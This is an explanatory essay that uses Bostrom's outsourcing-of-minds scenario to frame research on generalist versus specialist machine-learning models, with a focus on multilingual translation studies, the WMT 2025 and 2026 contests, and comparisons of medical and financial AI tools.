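# Generalist and specialist systems in machine learning, and what their record suggests about long-run selection

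## Integrated minds or separate modules: the question and the terms

In machine learning, engineers adjust a program using examples instead of writing out its rules. A generalist model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, translate letters, write code and answer medical questions. A specialist model is one that engineers trained, or trained further, for a single task or domain. Choosing which to build is mostly a practical matter of quality and cost, but some writers on the far future worry about a similar choice involving minds. They ask whether whole minds would survive long competition, or only collections of parts that users hire one at a time.

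### The outsourcing scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Its characters are uploads, a term *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) uses for hypothetical human minds that have moved into a digital format and run as software. In the scenario, engineers learn to isolate single faculties of such a mind and connect them to faculties from other minds, and a market in modules develops. A module here is a part with a fixed interface, which someone can build, replace or hire separately. An upload wonders why it should know arithmetic "when I can buy time on Arithmetic-Modules Inc.", a line Kaj Sotala quotes in his essay *Technology will destroy human nature*. It then hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to scan its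 goals and manage its assets. Uploads who keep all their faculties lose out because they do for themselves what others could do more cheaply. In Sotala's reading, people go on cutting away parts of their brains until no conscious experience is left.

Sotala compares a market in modules to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put a strand of viral RNA on a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. After 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The virus no longer had to produce a protein coat, so it didn't need the bases for one. The dish supplied what the virus used to provide for itself, and a market in modules would do the same for minds. The comparison slightly exaggerates the pressure on minds to shed parts, though, because Spiegelman's dish selected only for copying, while an economy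 rewards many different things.

Bostrom acknowledges that modules may work well together only if their makers tailor them to one another, fitting the arithmetic module to the language module and both to the executive one. Standardization would then fail, and the efficient unit might remain a bundle about the size of a human mind. He thinks this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident that it will happen.

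There is some reason to think that human brains, at least, meet the condition. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads, compares the brain to tangled old financial software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) asks readers to imagine dozens of such programs whose source code is lost, leaving only machine code. Abstracting one clean, generic financial system from them would be very hard, and he expects the same of brains. Rafal Smigrodzki replies that uploads will be an unfamiliar kind of software, so the analogy may mislead. A more serious weakness seems to be that, although tangled wiring makes it hard to extract a faculty from a brain, a firm that wants to sell arithmetic can build a calculator without ever looking at a brain.

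Hanson gives another reply in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a response to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander had written that harsh competition, together with the power to edit minds, "necessarily results in paring away everything not directly maximally economically productive". Hanson thinks this underrates existing minds. Their modules arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start over. He argues that breaks are part of being productive, that a wandering mind finds hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose to colleagues who are better at office politics. This is a decent argument that a competitive mind keeps many faculties, but a weaker one that a single owner keeps them all, since an upload could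 still rent a repaired module. Hanson also says explicitly that he offers no long-term assurances.

The best case for the bundle that I would put beside Bostrom's condition comes from a paper on merging minds.

Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist whose brain is directly linked to a physicist's. A phenomenon in economics may be connected to one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. Two separate experts could find the connection by talking, but one of them would first have to know that the conversation was worth having. Similarly, an upload that has given up its knowledge of physics can hire a physics module only after recognizing that it has a physics problem, even if every module were compatible with every other.

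### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two ways that minds of the older kind could lose. They might die out, or they might survive, and even multiply, while their share of the population shrinks. Suppose whole minds and outsourcers start out equal in number, and whole minds grow by 2 percent a year while outsourcers grow by 3 percent. After 500 years there are about 20,000 times as many whole minds as at the start, but they make up less than 1 percent of the population. Someone who cares about how many good lives there are might find that tolerable, but someone who cares about who runs the world would not.

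In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming displaced foraging, a historical case close to dying out. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but they got more food from a given area and so could support larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers migrated, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future like this, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent one. In the outsourcing scenario, none of these is in place.

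### How training works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

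For each batch of examples, the training program measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. This measure is the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and the program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − η × g

Here g is the gradient and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step many times. Nobody writes in any rules of grammar, but the parameters settle at values that predict grammatical text.

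Large models are trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, which uses broad data and happens before anyone has chosen a specific task. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result is a foundation model, which people can use to build many applications. Post-training then makes the model usable by training it on good examples or rewarding good answers. In fine-tuning, engineers train an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as one hospital's radiology reports. The arithmetic is the same, but fine-tuning needs far fewer examples because the model's parameters already encode a great deal.

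A tennis player who takes up squash goes through something similar. Years of general sport are her pretraining, and a month on the squash court is her fine-tuning. She improves faster than a beginner would because her footwork and timing carry over. This is transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. When she goes back to tennis, the wristy squash stroke has spoiled her forehand. This is interference, in which training on one task worsens performance on another.

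In a network, both effects come from the same formula. Take two tasks, A and B, that share parameters, with gradients g_A and g_B. A small training step on A changes the loss on B by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

When the two tasks pull the parameters in broadly the same direction, the dot product in the brackets is positive and the loss on B falls, which is called transfer. When they pull in opposing directions, the product is negative and the loss on B rises, which is called interference. A generalist model benefits from transfer among its tasks but is also subject to interference, while a specialist avoids the interference but loses some of the transfer.

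Training also bears on Bostrom's condition. When engineers train a whole network together, each layer adjusts to the outputs of neighboring layers, so the parts fit one another but have no standard interface. The result is an integrated system, whose abilities share the same parameters and working state and whose parts can't be sold separately. This integration is partly a choice, since engineers can also train parts separately to fit a common interface.

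### Four properties that come apart

A healthy human adult can do many things, has a closely connected brain, learns new subjects by general means, and is conscious. In machines, some of these traits can quite readily occur without the others, though people who argue about minds and modules often assume they go together.

Breadth is the range of tasks a system handles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that people considered chess the epitome of intelligence until the computer Deep Blue won the world championship, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Breadth is a poor guide to structure. A help desk that looks to customers like a single assistant may use a router, a component that decides which model handles each request, to pass their questions to a dozen unconnected models. That system is broad but not integrated, while a neural network that plays only chess can be integrated.

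A general learning method can produce narrow systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one training procedure for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. Sotala and Valpola think the brain does something similar, with most areas of the cortex running variations of one algorithm and specializing according to the input they receive. When surgeons rerouted visual signals to the hearing area in young animals, that area developed visual representations. Yet an adult who loses the area for color vision stays color-blind, because the neighboring regions have already specialized in other tasks. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that some neuroscientists dispute how uniform the cortex is, but how a system learned is still a separate question from how specialized it has become.

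Consciousness is the hardest of the four to place. Some 200 to 250 million fibers join the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola interpret evidence from patients whose fibers surgeons have cut as showing that one conscious mind became two. So integration may have a lot to do with how many minds a brain holds, but this doesn't mean that an integrated system is conscious. Even in an intact brain, a faint stimulus can cause measurable activity while the person sincerely denies having seen anything. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) says that no one really knows whether present AI systems are conscious.

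This matters for the last step of Bostrom's scenario, from divided minds to minds without experience. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the two dangers separately. Minds that outsource much of their thinking may become less distinct as individuals, and artificial minds may lack consciousness if it does not help them earn wages. Either could happen without the other, since hired modules might be conscious and an undivided artificial mind might have no experience. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, are highly uncertain whether the designs that give rise to consciousness have any commercial value, but they point out that some influential AI researchers are building in markers of consciousness to make systems more capable. Alexander wonders whether something like a mind could reappear in the economy as a whole, much as an ant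 colony seems more like an organism than an ant does. A contest between translation programs can provide evidence about breadth and, with more care, about integration, but it cannot settle any of these questions.

### What a win would count for

Suppose that specialists do their own task better than any generalist, whatever the buyer is willing to pay. This would be about the strongest support machine learning could give the outsourcing scenario, since the integrated mind would lose even with customers who ignore cost. The reason would still matter. If interference between tasks held the generalist back, then breadth itself is a disadvantage. If the specialist merely had private data, a generalist with the same data might catch up, and the result would have little to do with whether a mind is integrated or modular.

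Specialists might instead match a generalist, or fall slightly short of it, and win because they cost less to run. This would also support Bostrom's argument, which is about efficiency, but only for work that comes in bulk. If a specialist costs $50,000 to make and saves a tenth of a cent per question, it pays for itself after 50 million questions. A tax office might get that many in a season, but a specialist for a task that comes up twice a year would never recover its cost. A generalist could therefore lose most questions to specialists and still be indispensable for rare and unforeseen tasks.

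The result is harder to interpret when engineers need a generalist to make specialists. They may fine-tune specialists from a foundation model, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. The generalist cannot die out while people need new specialists made this way, although its share of the daily work may become very small. How long this protection lasts depends on how fast tasks change, because a finished specialist is a file that can be copied without the generalist. If technology eventually stagnated, as Assadi thinks it might, the old specialists could keep working with no new ones to replace them.

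A win for generalists needs the same care. Eric Drexler's forecast that AI will arrive as many separate services is about integration, so a broad product does not refute it if that product is a set of services behind one interface. Rapid change also makes outcomes hard to interpret. Assadi notes that when technology changes quickly, the practices that suit any one level of it have no chance to spread through selection. AI models go out of date within months, so a specialist can disappear because its builders moved to a newer foundation model, before anyone found out whether the specialist was the more efficient design.

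## Machine translation: from one model per language pair to general language models

Translation is the easiest case to follow because the task has stayed much the same while engineers have changed the design of the systems twice. They began with a separate network for each pair of languages, moved to single networks trained on many languages at once, and now often use general language models, for which translation is one skill among hundreds. Replacing many networks with one makes a system broader and more integrated. A firm with a separate Czech-to-English network can replace it without affecting its Finnish translations, but in a shared network the parameters that handle Czech also handle Finnish.

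### One network for 103 languages

Translating in every direction among N languages with a separate network for each direction takes N × (N − 1) networks, or 10,506 for 103 languages. Using English as an intermediate language reduces the number to 204, but a sentence going from Finnish to Korean then passes through two networks and accumulates errors from both.

*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues at Google, 2019) compared separate networks with a shared one, using 25 billion sentence pairs from the web. The amount of data per language ranged from about 35,000 sentence pairs to almost 2 billion. Researchers call languages with a lot of data high-resource and those with little data low-resource.

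The team first trained a specialist for each of the 204 directions, most with about 375 million parameters. It scored them with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Translating out of English, the specialists averaged 29.3 on the 25 languages with the most data and 11.7 on the 25 with the least. The team then trained one network of roughly the same size on all 204 directions, with a marker before each sentence indicating the target language.

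The multilingual network's performance depended on the mix of language pairs in its training data. When every pair appeared equally often, the network beat the specialists by large margins on low-resource languages, especially when translating into English, but became much worse on high-resource ones. Training on the pairs in their natural proportions preserved more of the translation quality for high-resource languages but lowered it for low-resource ones.

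Arivazhagan and colleagues attributed the trade-off between low-resource and high-resource languages to limited capacity. A single network replaced 204 separate ones, so each translation direction had fewer parameters to itself. Their final 103-language model was much better than the specialists on low-resource languages and about as good on high-resource ones. But conflicting gradients could produce the same trade-off, and a larger network would fix it only if the cause were limited capacity.

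### Interference as a shortage of capacity

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, tested this directly. They trained one network on a single language pair, trained another of the same size on that pair plus others, and compared the two losses on the pair they had in common:

I = (L_bi − L_multi) / L_bi

Here L_bi is the loss of the specialist and L_multi is the loss of the multilingual network. If L_bi is 2.0 and L_multi is 2.2, I is −0.1, which means interference of 10 percent. If L_multi is 1.8 instead, I is +0.1, which means that training with other language pairs has lowered the loss on this one. Shaham and colleagues call this synergy.

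The experiments varied five things: the size of the network, the number of examples of the language pair being measured, that pair's share of the training mix, the number of other languages, and their similarity to the languages in the pair. With 15.2 million Spanish examples, it made little difference whether the network also learned French or Chinese, but with only 118,000, French helped more. The number of other languages also made little difference as long as the total amount of their data stayed fixed. Spreading that data over fourteen languages instead of one was, if anything, slightly better for Spanish.

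The outcome depended mainly on the size of the network. On a language pair with 15 million examples that made up a fifth of the training data, networks with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference, a network with 176 million showed none, and one with 704 million showed clear synergy. Even when the largest network was trained on 3.8 million Spanish examples and 32 times as much data in other languages, its loss on Spanish was over 10 percent lower than the specialist's. Size mattered relative to the amount of training data. When the network's size and the number of Spanish examples both increased fourfold, the switch from synergy to interference occurred at the same mix of languages.

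Some of the interference in earlier work may have come from a poorly chosen sampling temperature. Engineers usually draw examples of a language pair with a probability proportional to D^(1/T), where D is the number of examples for that pair and T is the temperature. In this data set, a network at T = 1 is trained on about 332 Czech examples for every Gujarati one. At T = 5, then the usual choice, it is trained on about three. Shaham and colleagues found that in their two larger networks, a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better than 5, both for languages with many examples and for those with few.

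These comparisons all set a generalist against a specialist of equal size, and they show that specializing helps at 11 million parameters but usually doesn't at 704 million. This matters for the outsourcing scenario because competition on cost pushes buyers toward the smallest system that will do the job, and interference is worst in small systems.

### What it costs to add a language

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the price of breadth over a much wider range, in 774 training experiments with networks of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their networks predict text in many languages and were not built to translate, so the results are about multilingual ability in general. From the experiments they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. For a network trained evenly on K languages, the loss on any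 one of them is

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters. It shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and K^φ represents how much additional languages increase it. The last term is the loss from having too little text. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the language being modeled, and K^ψ represents how the other languages affect the amount of text that language needs. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data.

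The two exponents on K, the number of languages, were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each added language takes up a little of the model's capacity. The negative ψ means that what the model learns from one language helps it with others, so each language needs slightly less text of its own.

Suppose a company has a model for one language, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, and wants to cover four languages without losing quality. With K = 4, the capacity term is multiplied by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. Longpre and colleagues calculate that the company needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to return both terms to their original values. That is 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, or 68.5 billion tokens per language, about 32 percent less than the single language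 had.

Four separate models would have needed 4 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens in total. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the shared model takes 3.84 times as much compute to train as one specialist, only 4 percent less than the four specialists together. It also takes more compute to run, since every sentence goes through 1.4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. Its main advantage is needing less text, which matters a great deal for Swahili, with 770 million tokens in the researchers' collection, but little for English, with 2.8 trillion.

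This formula treats all languages alike. In a more detailed version, the researchers replaced D with a measure of effective data. It adds up the text in the target language, the text in three other languages that often appear alongside it, each with its own transfer weight, and all other text at one common weight. Repeated text counts for less each time. If Spanish had a weight of 0.3 for Portuguese (an invented figure), 10 billion Spanish tokens would count as 3 billion Portuguese ones. The formula explained 66 percent of the variation in loss on unfamiliar mixtures of languages with only the common weight, and 82 percent with the individual weights.

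Which languages share a network matters somewhat more than Shaham and colleagues' results suggest. When Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter networks on two languages at a time, pairs with a common script did better than pairs without one, but the average effect of sharing was negative for both groups. When one language helped another, the reverse was often not true. Limited capacity still looks like the main cause of interference, because the effect on badly matched pairs was closer to zero in larger networks. It probably isn't the only cause, since sharing still hurt performance at 2 billion parameters.

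The researchers also compared two ways of making a specialist. Fine-tuning a multilingual model on the target language gave better results at first, but a model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A specialist therefore doesn't need to start from a generalist if there is enough text. Of the six languages whose totals the researchers list, only English, Russian and French have at least 144 billion tokens. Training a Swahili model on that many would require repeating the 770 million available tokens about 187 times.

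### The 2025 translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest on newly collected texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers evaluated 60 systems in 2025. Competing teams submitted 36 of them, and the organizers added the other 24. Most of those 24 were general language models given a plain instruction to translate, and three were commercial translation services. The organizers chose difficult texts when they had enough material to choose from.

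Human annotators then judged the results in 16 language pairs. For 14 pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators classified the errors, and a formula converted these into a score. Since people could not read every system's output, automatic scores determined which systems they judged, usually about 18 per pair.

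The table gives the human rankings from Kocmi and colleagues for three systems: Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tencent's translation specialist Hunyuan-MT, and ONLINE-B, the only commercial service the annotators evaluated. A range means the differences between neighboring systems were too small to rank them separately. The rankings also include a human translation for every language pair except English to Italian.

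| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hunyuan-MT | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 1 | 4–7 | – |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 1–2 | 2–3 | – |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 4 | 11–16 | 12–16 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 1 | 19 | 14–15 |
| English to Chinese | 6–11 | 2–4 | – |
| English to Czech | 1 | 2 | – |
| English to Estonian | 2 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| English to Icelandic | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 1–4 | – |
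| English to Japanese | 2–4 | 8–12 | 8–14 |
| English to Korean | 1–3 | 1–3 | – |
| English to Maasai | 1 | 6 | – |
| English to Russian | 1 | 2 | – |
| English to Serbian | 1 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 1–3 | 4–5 | – |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2 | 3–7 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in 10 it did at least as well as the human translation. Another general model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, easily beat it in Egyptian Arabic. In English to Chinese it lost to Algharb, a specialist fine-tuned from a general model with 14 billion parameters. Algharb's win is less secure than the ranking suggests, because annotators for Chinese often disagreed with one another. Their scores on a shared set of passages had a correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic.

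The commercial services did poorly. Two of the three never scored well enough on automatic metrics to reach the human annotators, and the third, ONLINE-B, did so in only six language pairs. The official report doesn't reveal which company is behind ONLINE-B. It ranked below the best general model in every pair but above some others, including Anthropic's Claude 4 in Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says that engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task.

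### Hunyuan-MT and its teachers

Hunyuan-MT, a specialist model with only 7 billion parameters, came first in 15 of the contest's 16 language pairs on automatic scores. In the human rankings, its range of ranks included first place only for Italian and Korean.

The reason seems to be that Tencent trained Hunyuan-MT to do well on measures similar to those used in the contest's automatic ranking. In the last stage of training, the developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a high score. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the scores came from an automatic metric called XCOMET and from a language model acting as a judge. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same judging method with different language models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that automatic scores could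 favor systems that use similar metrics to choose among their own drafts.

For translation into Egyptian Arabic, Hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics, but human annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that metrics can miss if their input doesn't specify the target language.

Even so, Hunyuan-MT did very well in human evaluation for a model of its size. It ranked clearly above GPT-4.1 when translating from English into Chinese, Czech, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian. In a separate check of the Serbian translations, a researcher found 15 passages without errors, seven by Gemini, five by Hunyuan-MT and three by human translators.

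However, Hunyuan-MT owes much of this to general models. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had several leading large language models translate the same texts, then used those translations as examples to fine-tune Hunyuan-7B, Tencent's own small pretrained language model, into a translation specialist. They applied reinforcement learning afterward.

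All but one of the outside teams also used generative language models, most often by fine-tuning them. Charles University in Prague entered two small translation networks that it had trained from scratch as well, but neither reached the human evaluation. Systems trained only to translate had almost disappeared from the competition, and the specialists that replaced them could not have been built without a generalist model.

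The new specialists look strongest on cost. Translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote out long reasoning first, $32 with GPT-4.1, and $2 with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model the same size as Hunyuan-MT. If Hunyuan-MT costs about as much to run as Qwen, it is around 125 times cheaper than Gemini. Its translations in Czech and Russian were second only to Gemini's. A company with millions of pages to translate might reasonably choose Hunyuan-MT, as Bostrom's argument from efficiency predicts.

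### Specialists and general models in 2026

*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced a contest with several new languages, some with very little text available, such as Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Systems would also get extra instructions on how to translate, so a good entry now needed some skills besides translation. WMT (2026) offered entrants a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan and a separate contest in compressing models.

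Some teams have moved from training specialists to having general models do more computation for each translation. For the 2025 contest, a University of Amsterdam group fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model. A year later, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models write a series of drafts for each passage and compare them in pairs to choose the best.

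General models are also taking over the scoring of translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from the company Cohere, says that older trained metrics no longer track human judgments well, and uses the general model GPT-5.6 Sol instead. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) reproduces WMT26 figures on how well automatic judges agree with people. The general model Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.830, while XCOMET, the metric that had helped train Hunyuan-MT, reached 0.681. But a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older general model, reached 0.697, which was lower than the score for a metric that simply counts matching letter sequences.

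Automatic rankings of the 2026 systems put large general models near the top. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5 and similar systems do consistently well, while small general models, such as a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, are consistently near the bottom. But on the same contest's texts, Tencent's new 7-billion-parameter specialist translator scored 81.7 out of 100 in the company's own tests, compared with 72.7 for a general Qwen model almost four times its size. This fits Shaham and colleagues' finding in much smaller networks that breadth hurts performance most when capacity is scarce.

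Tencent's largest new translator has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 85.6, close to the best general models that answer immediately. General models that reason before answering did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 89.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 92.6. The size of the gap depends on the judge, though, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was itself one of the two models that gave these scores. When an OpenAI model judged, DeepSeek's lead over the specialist shrank from 7 points to 2.4, and the specialist moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Under either judge, the commercial engines from Microsoft, iFlytek and Volcano were far behind, and Microsoft Translator was the best of them.

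The new translators also provide a rough check on whether adding languages still increases interference. Tencent raised the number of languages from 38 to 102, and even its smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, improved on the languages in its main test. Its score for translation to and from Chinese, for example, rose from 80.8 to 85.9. Tencent also changed the training in other ways, so the extra languages may still have caused some interference, but too little to cancel the other improvements.

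Specialist models can do much worse on languages outside their training. The largest model in Tencent's previous generation scored only 63.9 in translation between Chinese and 64 languages that generation had not covered. After Tencent added those languages, the score rose to 91.5, about the same as that of the general model Qwen3.8-Max. When Tencent tested the new models on the WMT26 texts, it left out Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. A customer who needs a language that a specialist lacks has to wait for a new version or try a general model in the meantime.

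## Medicine, finance and biology: domain models against general language models

Unlike translation, which is a single task, medicine and finance are whole fields, with their own vocabulary and large stores of documents that rarely reach the open web. It seems reasonable to expect that a domain model, one trained on a field's own text, would beat a general model in that field. The cleanest test would change only the training text. Most published comparisons also change the model's size, the age of its foundation model, the effort put into its instructions, or its access to outside documents, any of which can decide the result.

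### BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as company filings and news from its archive, and 345 billion tokens of general text. On most financial tests the model beat the open general models of the time, including one more than three times its size.

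OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on public financial tests for which Bloomberg had reported scores. On questions that required arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent. GPT-4 scored 86 out of 100 and BloombergGPT 51 at judging whether a sentence of financial news was positive or negative. GPT-4 led by much less at classifying headlines, 86 to 82, and BloombergGPT led 61 to 57 at picking out names in financial agreements. Small networks fine-tuned for a single task beat GPT-4 on both headlines and names.

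OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training data, but it almost certainly used far more computation than Bloomberg did. The result therefore mainly shows that a large private archive did not make up for a difference in scale. The archive may still have been valuable, but nobody has tested this by training a model like GPT-4 on it.

Google used a cheaper method to build its medical specialist, Med-PaLM 2, which it announced in March 2023 and described in a paper that May. It fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on about 193,000 medical examples, nearly all of them multiple-choice exam questions. On MedQA, a fixed set of test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 got 86.5 percent right. GPT-4 got 81.4 percent when given five solved examples along with each question.

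Six months after that paper, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 percent without changing any of its parameters. Their method, Medprompt, searches the exam's training questions for the five most similar to the new one. It adds these to the prompt with GPT-4's step-by-step solutions, leaving out any that reached a wrong answer. Because language models tend to favor certain positions in a list, it then asks GPT-4 the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. Medprompt also came out ahead on the other eight medical data sets that Nori and colleagues tried.

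*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt as evidence that prompting alone can match or exceed medical fine-tuning. That seems right for these exams, but GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different base models, and nobody reported what the same fine-tuning would have done for GPT-4. Medprompt also used specialist material, because it looked up solved medical questions for every answer. Which model scored higher depended on the effort put into the prompt. GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 by 5 points with an ordinary prompt and led by almost 4 with an elaborate one.

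### The *Nature Medicine* study

By 2026 the best-known specialist medical systems were commercial products for doctors, such as OpenEvidence, which estimates that 40 percent of physicians use it. These products usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant guidelines and journal articles, and a language model writes an answer based on them. Their makers don't publish which language models they use or how they train them. The products may therefore be general models connected to a medical library. If so, only the library and the search are specialized, and a rival could in principle connect them to another model.

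Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), a team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, tested two such tools in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with grading criteria. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. These are the scores in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*:

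| System | MedQA (percent correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

A third test used 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three clinicians from a group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which were about as good as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

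OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its main objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have read the questions and answers during training. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that his company had chosen not to train on them. Such contamination could easily explain the MedQA results, where Claude led OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. But Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, points out that a year earlier OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam, and wonders whether anyone would have dismissed the exam if the tool had done badly.

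The makers also objected to the scoring. OpenEvidence cited one of its answers that lost 20 percent on HealthBench because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, argued that AI graders reward answers that resemble their own. The journal's reviewers had raised a similar concern, and the NYU team added the physicians' questions in response.

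Those questions were never public, so contamination can't explain that result. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that they found this test the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that ratings of the whole answer favor general models because they write more fluently. The NYU team published its grading criteria and some sample questions but not the full set, and OpenEvidence complained that the team hadn't explained how it selected the questions.

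OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the authors had asked for access to its API, which lets other programs send it questions, to power a competing medical AI at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require.

### Two studies with the opposite result

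Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence users, with each question matched to the physician's specialty. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was even larger on source quality.

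The general models could search the web, so access to outside documents does not by itself explain OpenEvidence's win. Answer length probably explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's was usually the shorter. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

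OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, though. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the evaluation, and about half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers on clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness, but by smaller margins.

The physicians in this study also preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench questions, reversing the NYU ranking on the same benchmark. This gives some support to the complaint about scoring. But when Feng and colleagues had AI models compare pairs of answers, the models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so the problem may lie more in HealthBench's fixed criteria than in the use of AI graders.

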